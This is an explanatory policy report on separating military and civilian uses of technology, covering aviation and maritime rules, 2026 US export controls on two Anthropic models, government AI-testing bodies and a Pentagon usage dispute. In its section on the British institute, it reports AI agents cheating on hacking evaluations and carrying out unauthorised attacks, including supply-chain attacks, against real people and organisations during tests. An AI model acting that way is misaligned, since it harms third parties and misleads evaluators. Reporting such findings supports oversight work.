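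Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them, which is difficult at night against city lights. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although staff were available to divide the work. When he told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, its crew missed part of the instruction because someone on board had pressed a microphone switch. The FAA could not show that it had done the required annual reviews of the helicopter routes. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) faults the FAA and the Army for their safety oversight and risk management.

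The collision is therefore poor evidence that a military exemption causes deaths, but the investigators did fault the Army's procedures, which prevented crews from turning on ADS-B Out in flight even after the sensitive part of a mission. This made military aircraft harder for others to detect. In a simulation, an alert system based on ADS-B would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received. Such systems work best when every aircraft broadcasts, so the exemption will matter more as more airliners carry receivers.

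The accident also shows that a duty of due regard achieves little if nobody checks the result. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of aeroplanes 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision alarm. One operator changed its procedures after it found out. The Army did not take part in the FAA's programme for sharing such data and did not ask the FAA for the data.

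Congress has struggled to narrow the exemption. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but it failed in the House after the Pentagon withdrew its support (Keen, *U.S. House Rejects ROTOR Act after Pentagon Withdraws Support*). The vote was 264 to 133, just short of the two-thirds majority the bill needed under a fast-track procedure. A rival House bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 7613*, would have limited the exemption by defining a "special mission". On 17 November 2026, leaders of the transport committees agreed to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that already had to broadcast, but left the military rules unsettled (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

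The armed services committees joined a final agreement on 7 December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Under the agreement, routine flights, proficiency flights and flights that carry other federal officials would no longer qualify for the exemption. An annual evaluation like the one in January 2025 would probably count as a proficiency flight. The FAA would have to review the exceptions every year, and auditors outside the Pentagon would examine how agencies used them. Congress had not yet passed the bill when the deal was announced. If the bill passes, the military will keep an exemption for sensitive missions but lose some of its freedom to decide which missions those are.

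### One set of rules at sea

The international collision regulations of 1972 apply to all vessels, military and civilian, on the high seas and connected waters. A destroyer that meets a container ship must keep a proper lookout, travel at a safe speed and give way when the rules require it. The regulations make limited allowances for military needs. For example, if a warship's design prevents it from carrying the standard lights, its government must get as close to the standard as it can.

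A change of use therefore makes almost no difference. If a navy lends an uncrewed patrol boat to the customs service, the boat must follow the same rules for avoiding other vessels as before. The same rules can cover both uses because they govern how a vessel behaves around others, and a merchant captain needs to predict a warship's next turn without knowing its mission.

Warships sometimes break the rules they share with civilian ships. In 2017 two American destroyers, *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The US Navy's own review found that the *Fitzgerald*'s crew had failed to follow the collision regulations. The Navy disciplines its own crews, so a foreign shipowner has limited power to enforce the rules against a warship. But investigators could still judge the naval and merchant crews by the same published standard.

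Maritime treaties apply the same manoeuvring rules to warships and merchant ships, but let navies decide how to build and equip their ships. The main safety treaty, SOLAS, exempts warships. Most large merchant ships must carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position, much like ADS-B Out, but warships need not.

The new code for autonomous ships keeps this division. Like SOLAS, it will not apply to warships, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's analysis of the proposed text, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted the code in May 2026 to make remotely controlled and autonomous ships as safe as conventional ones (IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026)). It took effect on 1 July as a voluntary standard for cargo ships of 500 gross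 tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard.

An autonomous naval supply ship would therefore have to follow the collision regulations but not the new code. If the navy later sold it to a shipping company in a country that applied the code, the buyer would have to show that its navigation software, remote controls and backup systems met the civilian standard. The ship's record of avoiding collisions in naval service would help, because the same traffic rules apply in both roles. Evidence about the software's design might be missing, as with the army's drone.

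The IMO plans a period of collecting data from governments on how the code works in practice, so that it can amend the rules. Since the code does not cover warships, the data will probably include little from navies, even if they operate some of the most advanced autonomous vessels. A navy could report near misses with merchant ships without revealing how its weapons or sensors work.

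## The 2026 export controls on two general AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two general-purpose AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export law against a particular frontier model. The controls lasted 18 days.

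### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

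Amazon researchers then reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

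Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

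On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use the model, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This order is understandable because officials knew who the trusted partners were, whereas almost anyone could have signed up for Fable 5.

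Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests that Anthropic's changes influenced the decision. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to stop the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards.

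Anthropic also committed to let officials test both the model and its safeguards before it released any model that significantly advanced security-related abilities. It would tell them quickly about serious bypasses, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass, because officials and the company had no agreed scale in June. Under the draft, the score depends on how much capability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique.

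### The two legal grounds

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, a catch-all control, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

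Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that provision to require a licence for every foreign person. The risk that Chinese military spies would use a model is a good reason to deny them access, but a weaker reason to deny it to a Canadian programmer. Officials could answer that a spy might pose as a Canadian, but a spy might also pose as an American, and the letter did not require a licence for Americans.

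Treating the model itself as controlled technology was also new. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint for a missile engine fits that definition well, but the letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary.

In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a narrower rule to control the weights of advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Exporters would have needed a licence to send weights anywhere if training the model had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and BIS would have refused applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule. Weights are files that someone can copy and send abroad,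 so they fit export law more easily than a service does.

### Deemed exports and remote use

The June letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which can also keep foreign engineers away from military work at a test site. The rule treats revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. It does not normally count permanent residents as foreign persons. Whether a company needs a licence usually depends on the technology and the person's country, but the letter required one for every foreign nationality.

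Someone who only uses a hosted model probably receives no controlled technology, because the weights and source code stay on the server. BIS addressed similar cases in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Under these opinions, a company could host ordinary commercial or dual-use software on an American server and let foreigners use it without exporting anything, provided they could not download the software and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

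Mayer Brown points out that those opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Its sponsors probably thought BIS lacked that authority, since otherwise they would have had little need for the bill.

The government's best reply is that a model can produce technical information that nobody put on the server. If a foreign user asked for working attack code and got it, that code might be controlled technology. Mayer Brown considers a similar reading, in which BIS wanted to control the models' offensive output and not AI models in general. That would justify restricting answers about hacking, but Anthropic's customers also lost help with contracts and spreadsheets.

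### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes legal drafting and case management software, sued the US government on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, which the company was building into its products. Legion argued that no export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

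Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so no court decided whether the controls were lawful. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, negotiated over the export controls instead of suing.

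By early December the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not issued a general rule on access to AI models. Its closest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers chips and took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers may need a licence too. Online shops and social media companies can still rent the chips for their recommendation systems.

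The rule controls the chips, so BIS did not have to decide whether remote use of software is an export. According to Wiley's alert, the rule narrows the earlier advice but does not completely reverse it. The rule also formally removed the 2025 control on model weights from the list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removal came five months after Commerce treated two models as controlled technology.

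Commerce has not given up the power it claimed in June. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). He was referring to companies that ignored the voluntary testing scheme in the June executive order. OpenAI had already agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request and apparently without receiving a letter. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, but competitors can infer that they might receive one too.

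Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for worrying models in a temporary category of the control list. All developers would then know in advance what might require a licence. Kessler said he expected the government to make more rules for frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Emergency measure or badly chosen tool

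In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. If officials thought a bypass might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later", because they could lift a mistaken suspension but could not take attack code back from a foreign intelligence service. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, so a broad enough bypass could have given the public abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic also admits that it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to such techniques.

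An is-informed letter suits an emergency because BIS can send one quickly. The bureau has used such letters to restrict sales of Nvidia's chips to China. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Kessler told Congress that a letter does not need their formal approval and that the June letter had not gone through such a review. Officials in those departments therefore had no guaranteed chance to ask whether a worldwide requirement was too broad.

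The evidence of an urgent threat that Anthropic could reproduce was weak. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers also agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

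The purpose of a control determines whether it matters that other models could do the same. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something new, so GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are strong evidence against the June controls. Under the second, it restricts any model with a dangerous capability, because waiting for proof of novelty may mean acting too late. But nearly every leading model has some dangerous capability, so an official who applied the second approach consistently would have had to write to Anthropic's competitors as well. Hoefer still expects agencies to drift towards the second approach, because it requires much less knowledge of what other models can do.

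The emergency argument therefore justifies the first few days of the controls better than the full 18. When officials first heard of the bypass, they could not know how far it extended, but they could soon test the comparison with other models. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but thought the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*.

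### Drones and models compared

The June controls differed from those on small commercial drones in almost every practical respect.

| | Small commercial drones | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials control | Aircraft that meet published measurements, such as flying time | Two named models |
| What counts as an export | Usually a shipment abroad | Any access by a foreign person |
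| How the seller learns the rule | From a published list, or sometimes a letter | From a letter to one company |
| How the seller tells users apart | Destination and checks for military customers | Nationality |
| Who pays for a needless restriction | The seller and its foreign customers | Every user, including Americans |
| Who pays for a missed danger | People whom an armed drone attacks | People whose systems a hacker attacks |

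A company selling quadcopters has a delivery address and can ask how the buyer plans to use them. The buyer may lie, but the question is at least about military use. Nationality is a poor substitute for that question. If Anthropic had been able to screen its users by nationality, an American criminal could have used Fable 5 without a licence, while Legion's Canadian developers would have needed one.

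Checking nationality at login would not have been enough either, because many people use a model through another company's product, which forwards their requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. Ordinary users would therefore give up some privacy for a nationality test that reveals little about their intentions.

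The new classifier sorts requests instead of people, which helps with the problem of distinguishability but does not solve it. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it may both begin by asking the model to find it. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so its effort to stop attackers also hinders defenders.

If BIS wrongly restricts a quadcopter, the mistake affects one sale at a time. The manufacturer can apply for a licence, and the customer can often buy a similar drone elsewhere. But with Fable 5, a single letter interrupted the work of customers around the world within hours. HSF Kramer now advises companies to plan for the sudden loss of American models. Some foreign customers may therefore choose suppliers that the US government cannot order to shut down, which would weaken later controls.

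Anthropic could withdraw its models the same evening and restore them the day after the controls ended. BIS could therefore have ordered a short suspension with a fixed end date, which would have limited the harm from a false alarm. A suspension would not work for a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

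## Who tests general AI models, and who sees the results

The Commerce Department's own AI testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had little influence on its decision to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Earlier that month, the White House had given the National Security Agency (NSA) the deciding role in a new classified testing scheme, and officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its results.

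### The civilian testers

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. On 20 November 2024, it set up a testing taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members included the digital and AI office and the NSA from the Pentagon, ten national laboratories from the Energy Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from the Department of Homeland Security.

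The members planned to develop tests together and share equipment and expertise. The tests' subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Security agencies therefore took part from the start, but the civilian institute chaired the taskforce, which included more than ten agencies by May 2026.

The institute also made some of its findings public. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, jointly tested two American models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and then published the results.

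Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow classified testing.

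The number of evaluations does not show how thorough they were, or whether any developer changed a model because of them. CAISI is also small and vulnerable to political pressure. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department removed a section about the new agreements from its website and did not explain why. No law requires developers or other officials to act on CAISI's findings.

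### What Executive Order 14409 changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 divides the work on advanced models among several officials and agencies.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build classified tests of hacking ability | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Decide what makes a model "covered" | The NSA's director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other Pentagon officials |
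| Design a voluntary scheme for early access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with developers | The national cyber director, the science adviser and NIST |

The order is ambiguous about whether the NSA's director decides which models are covered. It directs the three agencies to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read strictly, that phrase refers only to setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists and others take it to mean that the director also decides which models exceed the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI.

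A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, and can work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get it first. The government's 30 days come before that limited release, which may come well before a public one.

The order does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals for new models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what would happen if the 30 days ran out before testers had finished, or if they disagreed with the developer about how to fix a problem. It seems the developer could release the model anyway. But the government can pressure companies through contracts, research funding and export controls, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the export controls on Anthropic gave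 other developers a reason to cooperate.

The threshold covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a nerve agent would fall below it. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements, so the government now has two voluntary testing systems. Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

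### The halt to publication and the August framework

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

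CAISI still published some assessments during the pause. On 17 July it released one of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. NIST said that the model might resist hijacking and attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese models of this kind, but that people who ran it on their own computers could get round the safeguards. CAISI and the British institute also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found it worse at hacking than the leading American models. American officials had a commercial reason to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models. Neither report included results for an unreleased American model.

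In August the White House said it had finished the framework for voluntary testing on time. It did not publish the framework, name the models likely to qualify or say when testing would start, according to Campus Technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly read a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference. The White House agreed, so the three companies helped shape a framework that smaller developers could not read.

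Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking for a public framework. They wanted to know how officials would decide whether a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Defense One reported that the White House also told developers the scheme would not cover open-weight models, which people can download and modify. The British institute found in its own hacking tests that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, an open-weight model could reach the NSA's threshold within months of the first closed one. Testing such a model before release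 would be especially useful, because its developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, called for access to all the models that month, but he did not say which companies had agreed or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the developer's service, running it on government computers or using it to test the security of classified networks. The NSA could do all three without assessing whether a model was safe for the public.

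On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI has since become CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main contact in government. Its job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of models that may threaten national security, especially through hacking or biological or chemical weapons, and to work with defence and intelligence agencies on test methods.

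CAISI also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it defends American companies abroad while testing their products at home. This is a conflict of interest, but it differs from the NSA's because CAISI does not want to use the models to break into foreign networks.

The center still publishes guidance on methods. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. The center has also published practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test models.

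### Secrecy and independence

Hickok (2026), who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the tests stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok objects to how much else the order keeps secret. It does not require an unclassified report to Congress or give the government's auditors a role, and journalists and researchers could not use freedom of information requests to get the criteria or the results. Regulators of medicines and cars, by contrast, publish at least some of their criteria, and courts and outside experts can eventually review their records.

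Testers can publish results while keeping the questions private, as with a chemistry test that CAISSI worked on with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test, DualChem, which has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them during training. It announced that about 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and that the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

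The government could handle hacking tests in a similar way by keeping the questions and working attack code secret but publishing the scores. Criminals might use high scores to choose which model to misuse, but developers often advertise these abilities themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Under the current scheme, a hospital choosing a model would not know which tests the government had run or what counted as a pass.

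Some people who want the NSA involved also want results published. In a letter to officials, Republican Senator Ted Budd called the NSA's expertise critical for dealing with dangerous models and asked that CAISI be allowed to publish where possible. He argued that published findings also help outside researchers and the companies that develop tests.

The Brennan Center worries about the capacity of the three agencies that design the tests. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks broader expertise in AI. Of the three, the NSA has lost the least capacity, so it may end up with more influence than the order formally gives it. The Brennan Center says only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority.

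The Federation of American Scientists has a more modest proposal. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It wants the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and experienced staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from AI developers. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

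The assessors would be independent of the developers but less independent of the Pentagon, which pays for much of their work. The NSA sponsors one of the centres the federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. An assessor that relied on the NSA for money might hesitate to tell it that its threshold was wrong. Outside assessors could still find technical errors, and Congress could protect them further by requiring them to send their findings directly to Congress.

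### An independent tester inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon already has a tester that handles classified information and reports to Congress, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 because lawmakers did not trust the people who bought weapons to judge them fairly. The president nominates the director, the Senate votes on the nomination, and the director reports to the defence secretary rather than to the officials who buy weapons. A major weapon cannot enter full production until the director has reported on whether its trials were adequate and whether it worked under realistic conditions. Congress also receives that report, and the office publishes an unclassified annual report.

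Executive Order 14409 does not separate the NSA's roles as judge and user of AI models in this way. A separate testing office inside the NSA could keep its secrets but report to Congress without going through the people who want to use the models.

The law does not guarantee that such an office will have enough people. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work. The budget request that Liang described would cut the office further. The director can still refuse to endorse a weapon, but a smaller staff has less time to watch trials and check the data others supply.

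### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has close ties to national security, yet it publishes much more than CAISI, which is housed in a civilian agency. It tests leading models before and after release, advises the British and allied governments, and researches ways to make AI safer. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which Transformer calculates is almost six times CAISI's funding. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers and relies on developers for access to unreleased models.

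The institute added the word "security" to its name in February 2025 to reflect its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, according to the UK government. The government told Parliament that the institute's scientists work with the defence ministry's laboratory to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced models. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The institute moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, between June and November 2026.

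In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brought together two years of its test results. In 2026 it reported on named American models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software or services that other organisations rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, which could make a model's scores misleading.

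The institute has even disclosed a serious failure of its own. During a routine hacking test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and described its security changes and the work still to do. The incident is a reason for testers to publish their own mistakes as well as their findings about models, because other laboratories running similar tests can then check whether the same thing could happen to them.

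Transformer reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so the documents do not prove that it found fewer. But outsiders have more evidence of the British institute's contribution than of CAISI's.

The British example suggests that a tester can work with defence and intelligence staff and still publish. But the institute chooses what to release, and it is unclear how much of its work with the defence laboratory becomes public.

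| | CAISSI | NSA-led scheme | Pentagon test office | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | Commerce Department | Pentagon, with Treasury and CISA | Pentagon, separate from weapons buyers | Cabinet Office |
| What it tests | Security risks of AI models | Hacking ability of AI models | Major weapons in realistic conditions | AI models' abilities, behaviour and safeguards |
| Can makers refuse? | Yes | Yes | No, for major weapons | Yes |
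| Who sees results? | Officials and developers, with some public reports | Officials, and developers where appropriate | Pentagon and Congress, with a public annual report | Officials and developers, with many public reports |

### Where Congress might put a regulator

Lawmakers have considered several ways to strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee amended in June, would establish CAISI in law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million and had CAISI license private auditors of AI models.

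Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the government's AI testers from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving the testers to the Pentagon would put them in the same department as a major customer, the arrangement that Congress tried to avoid for weapons in 1983.

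By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in force.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Executive Order 14409 does not allow officials to demand such approval. Schiff was one of the five senators who asked in August for a public framework.

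The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Evaluators inside a company might see models long before the 30-day access period begins, including models the company never plans to release.

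A civilian regulator with the power to block a public release might not control a version built for a classified network. If Congress exempted classified versions, much as the EU's AI Act exempts military systems, the Commerce Department would test the public model and the Pentagon would test the classified one. The two departments would need a duty to report serious faults to each other. If Congress included classified versions, the regulator would need staff with security clearances and access to classified test sites. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow for classified testing, so Commerce would already have a basis for this work.

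## Can a developer's terms of use keep military uses apart?

A developer can also try to separate uses by contract. It sells roughly the same model to hospitals, companies and armies, and each customer agrees not to use it for certain purposes. This requires neither a separate military model nor a new law. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, which responded in early 2026 by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the label was lawful.

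### Two forbidden uses

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic protects the public version by training the model to follow human values, running safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

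By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two bans and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. At first, the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

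That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. According to a Fox News story that the radio station WFMD republished, the Pentagon said it had no interest in either forbidden use, so the dispute was officially about who would set the limits.

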